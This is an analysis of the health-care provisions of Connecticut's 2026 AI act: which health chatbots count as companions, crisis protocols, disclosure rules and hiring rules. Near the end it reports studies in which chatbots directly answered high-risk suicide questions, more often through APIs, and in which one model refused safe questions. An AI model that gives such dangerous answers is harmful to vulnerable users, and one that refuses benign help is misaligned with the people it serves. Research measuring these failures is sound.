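# Healthcare provisions of Connecticut's 2026 AI Responsibility and Transparency Act

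## The act and the parts of it that concern health care

Connecticut Public Act 26-15 is a state law on artificial intelligence (AI) and online safety that Governor Ned Lamont signed in May 2026. The enacted text, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), has 39 sections on subjects including companion chatbots, paid AI subscriptions, AI in hiring, whistleblowers at the largest AI developers, the state government's own AI, and minors on social media. The provisions that affect health care are scattered through the act rather than collected in one chapter: a definition that excludes some care tools from the chatbot rules, limits on chatbots that offer mental health services to minors, controls on state agencies' AI, and several studies and pilot programs.

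The legislature's analysts do not seem to have thought of the act as a health law. In June 2026, two of them summarized the session's new laws on licensing, facilities and the delivery of care in *2026 Acts Affecting Health Professions and Institutions* (Orlando and Dube, 2026). The 45-page summary covers topics from hospital nurse staffing to wheelchair repair, but it has no entry on AI and does not mention Public Act 26-15. This is modest evidence, because Orlando and Dube warn that they left some provisions out. The act's supporters described it similarly, however. *The C.A.R.T. Act*, a one-page guide from Connecticut House Democrats, has headings on consumers, children, workers, education and innovation, but none on health care.

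Senator James Maroney, who wrote the act with the governor and the attorney general, said that it "incentivizes healthcare innovation through a partnership with Yale", according to the Office of Governor Ned Lamont's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026). Yale's name does not appear in the act. The closest match is § 32, on a health AI competition, which refers to an unnamed center for health care innovation at a health system in the state.

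### Passage, signing and names

Earlier attempts at a comprehensive AI law in Connecticut had failed under threat of a veto from Lamont, according to the law firm BCLP's *Connecticut's Online Safety Act*. The 2026 attempt, Senate Bill 5, started in the General Law Committee, which handles consumer protection. The committee's text reached the Senate calendar on April 2 as File 338. On April 21 the Senate adopted Senate Amendment "A" and passed the bill. The House passed the same text on May 1.

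The amendment matters a good deal for health care because it replaced everything after the bill's enacting clause. Its text has the same title as the final law (Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026)). According to Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026), the amendment removed an AI program to improve health outcomes and a "safe harbor" program. It added the health AI competition, the pilot program for independent verification of AI models, and the new rules on state agencies' AI. It also changed the companion chatbot rules and the plan for a regulatory sandbox. Summaries from early April therefore describe the bill before these changes.

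The official bill page, Connecticut General Assembly's *Substitute for S.B. No. 5* (2026), still carries a statement of purpose from an earlier draft. In that draft, the state's Office of Health Strategy would run the health outcomes program and the Insurance Commissioner would help to take safe harbor applications. The act includes neither role. Orlando and Dube record that another 2026 law abolished the Office of Health Strategy from July 1 and gave most of its work to other agencies.

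The governor signed the act on May 27, according to both the official history on the bill page and the enacted text. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) gives May 11, but the official history shows that the bill received its public act number that day and did not reach the governor until May 14. The June dates in some reports come from later publicity. The governor's office announced the signing on June 2, and a June 3 report by the radio station WSHU, *CT passes new AI law adding regulations on chatbots, social media* (2026), describes officials gathering in Hartford as he signed, presumably at a ceremony.

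The law goes by several names. Its official title is "An Act Concerning Online Safety". "CART Act" is short for the Connecticut Artificial Intelligence Responsibility and Transparency Act, a name that appears in the House Democrats' guide but not in the enacted text. BCLP calls it the "Online Safety Act", and WSHU reports a different name, about protecting residents from AI-related harm.

### The provisions and their start dates

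In the table, an AI companion is AI with a natural language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can sustain a relationship across interactions, unless one of several exclusions applies. A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product for a limited time under lighter legal requirements. CUTPA is the Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act, the state's general consumer protection statute.

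| Provision | Whom it binds | What it requires or allows | Start date | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| §§ 4–6: AI companions | Operators, meaning those who provide an AI companion to a user or run one for a user | A protocol for suicide, self-harm and imminent violence; disclosure that the companion is not human; further limits for users under 18, including conditions on mental health services | January 1, 2027 | Attorney General, through CUTPA |
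| § 3: sandbox plan | Commissioner of Economic and Community Development | A plan for an AI sandbox, in consultation with the public health and insurance commissioners, among others | July 1, 2027; recommendations due January 1, 2028 | None named |
| § 16: provider research collaborative | Fellows of the Connecticut Academy of Science and Engineering, if a legislative leader asks for one | A study of several topics, including the benefits of a statewide research collaborative among health care providers | May 27, 2026; report due January 1, 2027 | None named |
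| § 32: health AI competition | State Comptroller, who may choose to take part; competitors who receive data | Permission for the Comptroller to help steer the competition and share deidentified data; a written promise from competitors not to reidentify or sell it | May 27, 2026, for the fiscal year ending June 30, 2027 | None named |
| § 33: verification pilot | Department of Consumer Protection; up to five independent verifiers | A trial in which outside bodies check AI models against standards for preventing injury and other harms | July 1, 2027; ends June 30, 2030 | Commissioner of Consumer Protection, who can suspend or revoke a verifier's approval |
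| § 37: inventory of state AI | Department of Administrative Services | A yearly public inventory of the AI systems that state agencies use | October 1, 2026; inventory due December 31, 2026 | None named |
| § 38: state agencies' use of AI | State agencies; for some uses, also entities acting for them | Compliance with state policies when AI helps to deliver public assistance or materially affects people's rights, safety or welfare; a published impact assessment for AI that an agency acquires | October 1, 2026 | None named |
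| §§ 7–14: employment decisions | Hospitals, but only as employers; makers of hiring software | Notice to applicants and employees; no defense to a discrimination complaint on the ground that software was involved | October 1, 2026; notice duties cover tools that employers deploy from October 1, 2027 | Attorney General, through CUTPA, for the notices; the state's human rights commission and the courts for discrimination |

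As of early December 2026, the health-related duties in force fall mostly on the state. The rules on agencies' AI apply now, and the Department of Administrative Services has until the end of the month to complete its inventory. The sections on the academy's fellows and the health competition took effect when the governor signed the act, although the competition section only permits the Comptroller to act. Private hospitals are already subject to the discrimination rule in §§ 13 and 14.

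The companion rules start applying to companies that run health chatbots on January 1, 2027. The sandbox plan and the verification pilot follow on July 1, 2027, and the hiring notices on October 1, 2027.

Two other sections relate to health only incidentally. Section 1, in force since October 1, 2026, covers any paid AI subscription that a business offers to a Connecticut resident, with no exemption for health products. Before charging for an AI symptom checker, for example, the provider must give the customer written notice of the key terms, including any usage limits and any right to reduce functions later, and the customer must accept them in writing. Section 39, on social media, will require platforms to show young users a mental health warning from 2028, but it does not regulate care.

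### Enforcement through consumer protection law

CUTPA forbids unfair or deceptive practices in trade or commerce. Those terms are broad, so the parties to an ordinary case may dispute whether particular conduct was unfair or deceptive. Under §§ 5 and 6 of the act, breaking the rules for AI companions automatically counts as an unfair or deceptive practice, so the Attorney General has to prove only the breach. If an operator never posted its crisis protocol on its website, as § 5 requires, it could not defend itself by arguing that the omission misled nobody. Both sections reserve enforcement to the Attorney General, but only § 5 expressly bars private suits.

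This puts a consumer protection lawyer in charge of rules that are partly clinical. Section 5, for example, requires "evidence-based methods" for detecting a risk of suicide, and repeat referrals must match clinical best practices. The act names the Commissioner of Public Health, whose department licenses hospitals and clinicians, and the Insurance Commissioner only as officials to consult about the sandbox plan. Neither commissioner enforces any part of the act.

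### Chatbots, clinical tools and insurers' review tools

The act defines AI broadly, as any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. That would cover a sepsis alarm as well as a chatbot, but the definition creates no duties by itself. Duties depend on who uses the system and for what. On that basis, health AI falls into three kinds, which the law treats very differently even when they all use the same language model.

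A patient-facing chatbot communicates directly with the person who has the health problem, for example by answering questions about a new diagnosis, sending reminders to take medication, or responding when someone describes a bad night. The companion rules can apply to such a chatbot because they protect a "user", meaning an individual who uses a companion for personal use in Connecticut. Whether a particular health chatbot counts as a companion depends on the exclusions in § 4.

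A clinical tool gives its output to a professional rather than directly to the patient. It may mark a suspicious area on a scan, warn that a patient is deteriorating, or draft a visit note for a doctor to correct. A doctor's use of the tool at work is not personal use, so the companion rules do not apply. No other section governs how a private hospital uses AI to treat patients. Medical licensing, malpractice law and federal rules on medical devices matter far more here. A state-run hospital may also have to follow § 38.

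An insurer's review tool helps with utilization review, the insurer's assessment of whether care is medically necessary and therefore covered. When the review must come before the care, it is called prior authorization. A decision to deny, reduce or end coverage is called an adverse determination. The patient may never see the tool, and the letter giving the decision may be the only sign that software was used. The act's companion rules don't apply because the patient has no conversation with the tool, and the act has no section on private insurers' coverage decisions, so those decisions are left to insurance law. However, § 38 extends to companies that review care on behalf of a state agency.

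### Hospitals as employers

Sections 7 to 14 apply to hospitals as they do to any other employer. They cover software that processes personal data and whose output meaningfully alters a decision to hire, promote, discipline or dismiss someone, or to set the terms of a job. The definition leaves out decisions about scheduling and planning, productivity monitoring, and workplace health and safety, which is a large exception for an employer that runs around the clock. A program that ranks applicants for nursing posts would therefore qualify, but one that only builds the shift schedule would not.

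A hospital will have to tell applicants and employees in plain language when they are interacting with a tool that it deployed on or after October 1, 2027, unless this would be obvious to a reasonable person. Before making a decision with such a tool's help, it must also give the person a written notice. The notice must name the product, state its purpose and the kind of decision, and provide a contact. It must also describe what personal data the tool will use, where the data come from and how the tool will assess them. A vendor that sold or marketed the tool for such decisions must supply the information the hospital needs, and it can agree by contract to take over the notice duties. The hospital and the vendor may withhold trade secrets if they disclose that they are doing so and on what basis.

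Under the act, someone who applies for a job in a radiology department will be entitled to know that software helped rank the applications, but patients get no comparable right, even when the same department runs their scans through software.

If an employer commits breaches through the end of 2027, the Attorney General may, but does not have to, first offer it 60 days to correct them. The notice duties begin in October 2027, so this grace period covers only their first three months.

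The discrimination rule is already in force. Since October 1, 2026, a hospital facing a complaint of bias in hiring or dismissal cannot cite its use of software as a defense. It can present evidence that it tested for bias, and the commission or court may consider how good and how recent the testing was and what the hospital did about the results. Under Section 26, in force since the same date, an employer that files the federal notice of a mass layoff or plant closing must also tell the state Labor Department whether the job losses are related to AI or another technological change. For example, a hospital system that automated its billing and cut enough staff as a result to trigger the federal notice would have to disclose the connection.

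## Which health chatbots count as AI companions

The companion rules apply to a health chatbot only if it meets the definition in § 4 of the act and none of the definition's exclusions applies. Otherwise, its operator doesn't need a crisis protocol or have any of the other companion duties. The act has no lighter set of duties for health tools.

### The basic definition

In the text that the Connecticut General Assembly enacted, an AI companion has four elements:

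1. It is AI, which the act defines broadly. But a phone system that plays the same recorded reminder to every patient infers nothing from its inputs, so it is not AI.
2. It has a natural language interface. A blood pressure app that people operate entirely through buttons and charts does not, even if AI analyzes the readings.
3. It gives "adaptive, human-like responses to user inputs". The act mentions "anthropomorphic features" as one way of doing this, but not the only way. Almost any chatbot built on a large language model will meet this element.
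4. It is "able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions".

The fourth element is the hardest to apply because the act does not define "relationship". The word could mean an emotional bond, or only that the chatbot remembers a person and picks up where the last conversation ended. "Able to" refers to what the product can do, whatever its maker intended. A chatbot that erases everything after each session probably does not meet this element, but it is unclear whether one with a memory does.

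The exclusions give some support to the broader reading. The legislature excluded customer service chatbots, smart speakers and school tools, which would have been less necessary if the definition covered only products meant for companionship. This is not conclusive, since drafters often add exclusions out of caution. But none of the four elements concerns marketing or emotional purpose, so a health chatbot may legally be an AI companion even if people wouldn't ordinarily call it one.

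A "user" must be using the companion in Connecticut, regardless of where the person lives or where the hospital is. A Massachusetts resident who consults a health chatbot during a stay in Hartford is a user, but a patient of a Hartford hospital who consults one from home in New York is not. The use must also be personal, which presumably includes asking about one's own health, even when a hospital supplies the chatbot.

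An "operator" can be an individual or a "business entity". Business entities include any corporation, with no exception for nonprofits, so most private hospitals can be operators. It is less clear whether a state-run hospital can be one, because a state agency is not obviously a "business organization".

### Chatbots used for care in a facility

Section 4 has seven exclusions. Three concern video games, smart speakers and school tools. The other four can matter for health care, and a product needs to fit only one to be excluded.

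The facility-care exclusion covers a chatbot that a business uses only for listed purposes and that is not "marketed to consumers as a companion". The listed purposes include the business's own operations, customer service, technical assistance, education, and "assisting or supporting patient or resident care services in a facility". Neither condition concerns human traits, so a bedside assistant with a name, a face and a soothing voice can qualify.

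Section 4 does not define "facility". A hospital or nursing home must be one, and a dialysis center probably is. The important open question is whether a patient's home counts. A hospital could argue that its follow-up calls support care it gave in the building, but the more natural reading is that the care itself has to take place in the facility. The "customer service or support" category might still cover a call about a bill or an appointment, but probably not advice about an infected wound.

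The word "only" also limits the exclusion. A hospital can presumably use a chatbot for several listed purposes, such as booking visits and answering bedside questions. But if it also lets the chatbot keep lonely patients company at night, that purpose is arguably not on the list, and the hospital may lose the exclusion for the whole product.

### Treatment-support tools

The treatment-support exclusion is the one written specifically for health care, and it applies wherever the patient is. It covers AI used "solely" for health education, clinical support, medication reminders, guidance on managing a disease, or "other treatment-support functions". The last phrase is broad, but "solely" restricts the exclusion, just as "only" restricts the facility-care exclusion.

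Neither word makes clear whether the operator's use or the patient's use counts. It seems more workable to look at why the operator deploys the tool and what the operator allows it to do. Any patient can start telling a diabetes chatbot about a divorce, and if that were enough to defeat the exclusion, no chatbot that accepts free text could rely on it. Looking at the operator's use, a diabetes chatbot would still qualify for the exclusion if it steered the conversation back to blood sugar, but not if it discussed the divorce for an hour.

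The tool must also meet three conditions.

**It does not present itself as a human being.** This is the easiest condition to check. A caller that introduces itself as "Anna from your care team" without saying it is automated probably fails. A very lifelike voice that opens by saying it is a computer probably passes, because the condition concerns how the system presents itself.

**It does not use anthropomorphic features.** The act does not define these. They could include a robot's face, a human first name, a voice that laughs or hesitates, remarks such as "I'm so glad you're feeling better", or even a chatbot's use of the word "I". The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research paraphrased the condition as a bar on "human-like features", which is no more precise.

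A product is a companion only if it gives human-like responses. If every human-like response were also an anthropomorphic feature, any chatbot that needed the exclusion would fail it, so the condition must mean something narrower than fluent conversation. It most likely covers a name, a face, a personality or claims to have feelings. Whether it covers a synthetic voice is less clear, especially for patients who cannot read a screen.

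**It is not designed to meet a user's social or emotional needs.** This condition depends on the chatbot's design, not its effect, so a plain medication reminder does not become a companion if a patient grows fond of it. Programs that offer encouragement are harder to classify. A program that helps people stop smoking may console someone after a relapse because consoled people are more likely to try again. Its maker would say that the purpose is treatment, but the Attorney General could reply that consolation meets an emotional need whatever the purpose.

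### Narrow tools

The narrow-tool exclusion covers any "narrow, task-specific tool" that deals with a discrete topic or function, unless its primary function is to discuss mental health. Other states have similar exclusions, but Connecticut's appears narrower because of the mental health limit, according to *SB 5 in Five*, a Future of Privacy Forum analysis.

The narrow-tool exclusion has no conditions on names, voices or emotional design. A diabetes coach with a cartoon face and a cheerful personality probably fails the treatment-support exclusion, but it may qualify as a narrow tool because diabetes is a discrete topic. "Primary function" is less strict than "solely", so the coach could briefly discuss the distress of living with a chronic disease and still qualify, provided that it remained narrow overall. A chatbot for all health questions would have difficulty qualifying, since health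 as a whole is hardly a discrete topic.

The operator seems to have the stronger argument, though no court has yet ruled on it. The Attorney General could object that the operator's reading makes the treatment-support conditions nearly pointless, because they forbid anthropomorphic features in health tools but most of those tools can use another exclusion that allows these features. Courts do sometimes apply a specific provision over a general one. But § 4 joins its exclusions with "or", and nothing in it requires a health tool to use the health exclusion. The conditions would also still matter for health tools too broad to count as narrow, and for those that deal mainly with mental health.

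### Seven products

The table applies the definition to seven imagined products.

| Product | Result | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window on a hospital website that books appointments | Clear: not a companion | Booking is customer service, which the facility-care exclusion lists, and it is also a narrow task. The chat window may not be able to sustain a relationship anyway. |
| Automated caller named Grace, with a warm voice, that phones patients at home for two weeks after discharge and remembers their answers | Arguable: probably not a companion | Grace probably fails the treatment-support exclusion because of the name and voice. The facility-care exclusion is doubtful because the patient is at home. Checking on discharged patients is a discrete function, so the narrow-tool exclusion probably applies. |
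| Diabetes coach that sends plain text and has no personality | Clear: not a companion | The treatment-support exclusion names disease management, and the narrow-tool exclusion is a fallback. If the maker adds a name and a face, the result depends on the fallback and becomes arguable. |
| Companion robot that a nursing home buys for its residents | Arguable | The robot fails the treatment-support exclusion because it meets social needs, and it is not a narrow tool because it chats about anything. The facility-care exclusion may apply, depending on its use and marketing. |
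| Therapy-exercise app for adults that adapts to what they write and remembers past sessions | Arguable: probably a companion | Its main function is mental health, so it is not a narrow tool. It fits the treatment-support exclusion only if easing anxiety does not count as meeting an emotional need. |
| General assistant with a memory, asked about a rash | Arguable: probably a companion | People use it for everything, so none of the health exclusions fits. The result depends on whether its memory makes it able to sustain a relationship. |
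| Note-taking tool used only by clinicians | Clear: no companion duties | Clinicians use it for work, so it has no "user". The patient whose visit it records does not use it. |

The nursing home robot is probably the hardest case. Its maker might sell it only to nursing homes, as a "companion robot". A product loses the exclusion if it is marketed as a companion "to consumers", but a nursing home is not a consumer in the ordinary sense. The exclusion also requires the home to use the robot only for a listed purpose. The home could argue that relieving loneliness is part of resident care, and its argument would be stronger if staff included the robot in residents' care plans.

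Exempting robots built to befriend nursing home residents would fit badly with Senator Maroney's stated aim for the bill. On the day the Senate passed it, he said its safeguards would keep "children and seniors safe from potential harms from chatbots", according to Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Senator Maroney Leads Passage of Bill to Protect Residents from AI Harms* (2026). A press statement is weak evidence of what a clause means, however. If a family buys the same robot from a maker that advertises it to families as a companion, the facility-care exclusion does not apply and the robot is clearly a companion.

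Section 6 suggests that the treatment-support exclusion does not cover every therapy app. It lets a companion "designed to deliver mental health services" offer them to minors under certain conditions, so the legislature must have thought that some mental health chatbots are companions. If the exclusion covered them all, that part of § 6 would have almost nothing to regulate. The therapy app's maker could answer that this exclusion, unlike the narrow-tool exclusion, has no mental health limit, and that practicing exercises between appointments supports treatment. That argument is strongest for an app that only drills a technique a therapist has assigned, and much weaker for one that invites people to talk about whatever is upsetting them. An app that offers fixed exercises through buttons would not count as a companion, because it has no natural language interface.

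The definition classifies whole products, so the general assistant is a companion for all of its personal users in Connecticut or for none of them, and the question about the rash does not affect its status. Its maker can argue that remembering someone's allergies is not a relationship. FPF also describes the definition as more targeted than those of Nebraska and Idaho, because it focuses on systems that can sustain a relationship over time. However, an assistant that remembers months of conversations and adapts its tone to the person comes close to sustaining a relationship in the ordinary sense.

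### When a hospital configures a vendor's model

One company may train the model behind a hospital chatbot, another may build a product on it, and the hospital may adapt that product for its patients. The upstream-developer exclusion covers anyone who supplies an AI model or system to someone else, to the extent that the supplier does not "solely determine" the model or system's "specific use case, user interface or deployment context".

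The clause is oddly drafted because it excludes "any individual or entity" from the definition of a type of AI, which would not cover people or companies anyway. It presumably means that the supplier does not count as an operator, while the product can still be a companion.

Suppose a hospital licenses a general model and builds its own recovery assistant, and no other exclusion applies. The hospital writes the instructions, designs the screen and decides which patients get access. It is fairly clear that the hospital is the operator, because it provides the assistant to patients, and that the model's developer is excluded, because it determined none of those three things.

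If the hospital buys a finished assistant and chooses only its name, its greeting and the patients who will use it, the hospital is still an operator because it provides the assistant to patients. The definition does not limit a companion to one operator, and the Attorney General could argue that the vendor is one too, at least for problems that the interface causes. The act joins use case, interface and deployment context with "or", and the vendor designed nearly all of the interface alone. The vendor would respond that it did not solely determine how the assistant reaches the public.

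If a doctor only recommends a consumer app, the app's maker determines everything and is the operator. The hospital probably does not "provide" an app by mentioning it, though that would be harder to argue if the hospital paid for patients' accounts.

The exclusion mentions "end users" separately from the person who receives the system, which suggests that the recipient is a business between the supplier and the public. A very literal reading could exempt everyone from being an operator. The hospital could argue that it supplies the system to "another individual", the patient, and did not solely determine its design. A company with a general assistant might argue that each user chooses the use case. A court is unlikely to prefer a reading that leaves a companion with no operator.

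A hospital in this position may have to answer to the state for the behavior of a model it did not build and cannot inspect. The act's hiring rules address this problem by requiring vendors to supply information and allowing them to take over an employer's duties by contract. The companion sections do neither. A hospital can negotiate for technical help and reimbursement for losses, but nothing in those sections lets it transfer its duties to the vendor.

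### How the definition changed in the Senate

The committee version of the bill (Connecticut General Assembly File 338) had a simpler definition, with no exclusion for health care. Senate Amendment "A" (LCO 4418) introduced the wording that became law. Another amendment, which Maroney filed alone (LCO 4261), has a definition somewhere between the two. It is presumably an earlier draft, since its LCO number is lower.

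| Feature | Committee version | LCO 4261 | Amendment "A" and the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic test | Communicates in natural language and simulates human conversation | Human-like responses and ability to sustain a relationship | Same as LCO 4261 |
| Care in a facility | No exclusion | Excluded unless the chatbot sustains a relationship and is likely to cause emotional attachment | Excluded unless marketed to consumers as a companion |
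| Treatment support | No exclusion | Excluded on three conditions | Same as LCO 4261 |
| Narrow tools | No general exclusion | No general exclusion | Excluded unless mainly about mental health |
| Upstream developers | No exclusion | No exclusion | Excluded unless they solely determine the use, interface or context |

Under the committee version, the diabetes coach would very likely have counted as a companion, because it simulates conversation and coaching is neither customer service nor another business use the committee had excluded. The post-discharge caller would probably have counted too. The scheduling bot would still have been outside the rules as customer service, and the clinicians' note-taking tool as internal use.

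The committee version was broader in some respects, but it excluded systems "primarily designed" for, and marketed as, research assistance, technical assistance or improvements in efficiency. A general assistant sold as a research aid might have qualified for that exclusion. The act mentions research and technical assistance only in its exclusion for chatbots with listed business uses, which does not cover a general assistant that people also consult about relationships and symptoms such as rashes. The only new provision that could keep such a product outside the definition is the requirement that an AI companion be able to sustain a relationship.

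The wording of LCO 4261, in the Connecticut General Assembly's files, also bears on the nursing home robot. Its exclusion for facility care would not have covered a robot that builds relationships with residents and is likely to make them emotionally attached. Amendment "A" uses a marketing test instead, although its exclusion for smart speakers still refers to emotional attachment. A nursing home could argue that the drafters knew how to write an attachment test and chose not to include one for care facilities. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, since legislators may have had other reasons for the change or may never have considered robots.

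Some descriptions of the final law still resemble the committee version. Garfunkel Wild's *Connecticut Enacts the AI Responsibility and Transparency Act* (2026), a law firm's alert from June 19, describes the rules as covering chatbots that "simulate human conversation" and does not mention the relationship element. It quotes the treatment-support conditions accurately but omits the other three exclusions discussed here. The exclusion applies only to the companion rules, so a paid diabetes coach must still comply with the subscription rules in § 1, but the alert describes excluded tools as exempt from the act's requirements generally.

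### Testimony from hospitals and the technology industry

The General Law Committee heard testimony on March 4 about an earlier draft of Senate Bill 5 and about Senate Bill 86, the governor's AI proposal. In *SB 5, An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), the Connecticut Hospital Association welcomed the help for people in crisis, the protection of minors, and the plan to set expectations for "AI that functions as a companion or human substitute". It did not ask for health tools to be excluded from the companion definition.

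The association did seek a health exemption from a different section, on labeling synthetic digital content. It feared that the section could restrict AI-generated clinical reports, radiology images and 3D models, and proposed an exception for any "legitimate medical or healthcare related purpose". Amendment "A" later removed that section. The act instead has a rule on embedded data that shows whether AI made or altered content. FPF notes that this rule applies only to publicly accessible systems with more than a million monthly users.

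The association also objected to the employment sections and to a plan to give researchers deidentified patient data from Connie, the statewide health information exchange. It wanted the employment sections removed because, in its view, they treated AI in hiring as discriminatory by default. It warned that researchers might be able to reidentify patients by combining the Connie records with commercial data.

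The association was much warmer about the governor's bill, Senate Bill 86. Connecticut Hospital Association's *An Act Addressing Innovations In And The Responsible Use Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) praised the bill's inventory of state data and its privacy controls, and said that it "strikes the right balance". The next day, the association told its members in *Connecticut Lawmakers Consider AI-Related Bills* (2026) that it supported Senate Bill 86 and opposed Senate Bill 5 as drafted. That summary is accurate but leaves out the association's support for the companion provisions.

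Other health organizations testified, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026). Middlesex Health's testimony was largely the same as the hospital association's. LeadingAge, which represents providers of services for older people, was mainly concerned about the hiring rules. Yale New Haven Health asked for "targeted technical amendments" to deal with existing uses of AI in health care, and Yale University raised similar concerns. The report does not identify which sections those amendments would have changed.

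The clearest objection to the companion definition came from a technology industry group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026), which called the definition "open-ended" and subjective. It warned that the definition could cover customer service chatbots and wellness apps that respond to prompts about a person's goals or progress. The act now excludes many such products, but it is unclear whether CCIA's comments led to the change. The committee's report says that stakeholders' feedback shaped its substitute bill, but that bill had no health exclusions.

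## Suicide and self-harm protocols and disclosure of AI

From January 1, 2027, § 5 of the act will allow an operator to offer an AI companion in Connecticut only if the companion has a crisis protocol and the operator has taken reasonable measures to stop it from claiming to be human. The section also requires notices, in some cases, that the user is talking to AI. These rules protect adults and minors, but only when they use products that count as companions.

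### The crisis protocol

As the protocol's first step, the Act requires the companion to use "evidence-based methods" to detect anything a user expresses that clearly indicates a risk of suicide, self-harm or imminent physical violence. "I want to kill myself" clearly meets that standard. "My family would be better off without me" is a recognized warning sign, but an operator could argue that it doesn't clearly indicate a risk. Because "imminent" applies only to violence, a plan to harm oneself next month counts, but a threat to hurt someone else next month may not.

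FPF points out that the act does not define "evidence-based methods" or "clinical best practices". An operator with published test results for its detector would have a strong case that it complies, unlike one that relied on an untested list of alarming words. Section 5 requires a protocol, not perfect detection, so a single missed message is probably not a breach. The duty to refer someone also arises only when the companion detects signs of suicide or self-harm risk. A weak detector therefore triggers fewer duties, and the evidence requirement is the main safeguard against operators exploiting this.

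The protocol must also include measures to prevent any output that encourages suicide, self-harm or physical violence, imminent or not. The word "encourages" leaves a gap, because a chatbot's factual answer about how lethal a method is may endanger someone without encouraging anything. The Attorney General could argue that giving such facts to a person who has just disclosed a plan amounts to encouragement, but the text does not settle the point.

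Once the companion detects a risk, it must refer the user to appropriate resources for mental health evaluation and treatment, including 988, the national suicide and crisis line. It must make the same referral when a user threatens somebody else. Section 5 does not require the operator to call the police, warn the possible victim or have a person read the conversation.

If the user expresses such a risk again after a referral, the companion must refer the user to mental health services in a way consistent with clinical best practices and expertise. The act sets no time limit, so "again" could mean two minutes or two months later, and the companion needs some record that it has already made a referral. Repeating the same message and phone number probably isn't enough, because then this clause would add nothing. A companion might instead ask whether the person is safe right now, help find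 an open clinic, or offer to place the call.

Read literally, this clause would have a chatbot company refer a suicidal user to its own services, because Section 4 defines a mental health service as one "provided by an operator". The legislature is very unlikely to have meant that, and § 6 uses the same phrase for care from a licensed professional.

The operator must post the protocol prominently on its website. It does not have to file the protocol with the state or publish how often the companion makes referrals.

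### The ban on claiming to be human

Every operator must take reasonable measures to prevent its companion from claiming to be human, including when someone asks, and from contradicting a disclosure that it is not human. This rule applies even when the product is obviously software. For example, a robot logo would not excuse an operator whose therapy app tells a user "I'm a real person, I promise", although the operator may have a defense if it took sensible precautions and the answer was a rare failure.

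The disclosure rule is harder to apply to role-play. If a user asks an AI companion to play their brother so they can practice a difficult conversation, the companion will say things that only a human could truthfully say. A court would probably not treat this as a claim to be human, because the user knows the companion is playing a role. But if the user stops and sincerely asks who they are talking to, the companion has to drop the role.

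### When and how often a notice is due

Unlike the ban, the notice duty applies only if the companion would lead a reasonable person using it to believe that they were dealing with another human. A lifelike voice on the phone could easily do that, but a text window headed "AI assistant" probably would not, so its operator may never have to give notice.

An operator required to give notices can keep a written notice on the screen throughout the interaction, regardless of the user's age. Otherwise, it must give a spoken or written notice at the start of the user's first interaction in any 24-hour period and repeat it during continuous use, at least every hour for users under 18 and at least every three hours for adults.

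| User and session | Notices due without a permanent label |
|---|---|
| 16-year-old, continuous session of two and a half hours | At the start, one hour and two hours |
| Adult, continuous session of seven hours | At the start, three hours and six hours |
| Adult, six chats of 20 minutes in one day | At the start of the first chat only |

The adult schedule in the table follows a cautious reading of the act, which requires a notice "during each three-hour-period" and may allow an operator to give it somewhat later within each period. The act also does not specify how long a pause must be before a session stops being continuous, so it is unclear whether a teenager who puts the phone down for ten minutes to eat starts a new session afterward.

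A larger problem is that the notice schedule in § 5 depends on the user's actual age, while the special protections for minors in § 6 apply only if the operator knows or has reason to believe that the user is under 18. An operator that reasonably took a 16-year-old for an adult and gave notices every three hours would still have broken the § 5 rule as written. The easiest solution is a permanent label, or hourly notices for everyone, which FPF also expects may become the practical default. A voice-only companion has no screen for a label, so it would have to interrupt the conversation to give notices.

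### Tests of chatbots with questions about suicide

Ryan McBain of RAND, a nonprofit research organization, and colleagues published the best-known test in *Psychiatric Services* in 2025. *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* (Petrova, 2025) describes the design. The researchers wrote 30 questions on suicide statistics, methods and help for suicidal thoughts. Thirteen psychiatrists and psychologists rated how dangerous a direct answer to each would be, on a five-point scale. The researchers then asked each of three chatbots every question 100 times and coded whether each of the 9,000 responses gave specific information or refused, deflected or generalized. They tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro in October 2024, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered High-Risk Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*.

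None of the chatbots directly answered any question in the most dangerous category. In the next category, ChatGPT answered directly 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%. Gemini was also cautious with the safest questions, answering only 25% of them, while the other two answered all of them. Petrova reports that when ChatGPT did refer people to a hotline, it consistently gave an outdated number instead of 988. That mistake alone would make a referral inadequate under § 5.

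Several of the same researchers repeated the test on newer models in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026). They put the 30 questions to GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Scout. They asked each model every question 100 times through its company's public chatbot and 100 times through the application programming interface (API), which developers use to build a model into their own products. An AI model classified the 30,000 responses, and its classifications matched those of human coders on 96% of a sample of 300.

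| Clinicians' risk rating | Direct answers in public chatbots | Direct answers through the API |
|---|---|---|
| High | 48.4% | 80.1% |
| Very high | 4.6% | 24.8% |

The gap matters for health care because a hospital that builds its own assistant on a licensed model usually connects through the API and may not get the safeguards that the model's developer added to the public chatbot. Claude, the most striking example, gave no direct answers to the most dangerous questions in its public chatbot but answered 289 of 600 through the API. ChatGPT showed the opposite pattern, answering one of 600 through the API and 35 in the public chatbot. Cantor and colleagues sent their API questions without any developer's instructions, so a real product with its own safety instructions would probably fall somewhere between the two columns.

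Newer models were not always more cautious. The 2024 test, which also accessed the models through developers' cloud services, found no direct answers in the most dangerous category. By 2026, both Claude and Gemini gave some through the API. An operator therefore cannot assume that its protocol will still work after switching to a newer model, but § 5 does not expressly require the operator to retest it.

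Direct answers can be useful, as when a user asks for help with suicidal thoughts or similar guidance. The models answered these requests directly 91% of the time through the API but only 72% in the public chatbots. The chatbots' extra safeguards seem to have blocked some useful answers along with the dangerous ones. About two-thirds of direct answers to high-risk and very-high-risk questions included a crisis referral. Not every missing referral would breach § 5, because many of the 30 questions do not clearly indicate that the user is at risk and could come from a student or a nurse.

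### Missed warnings and false alarms

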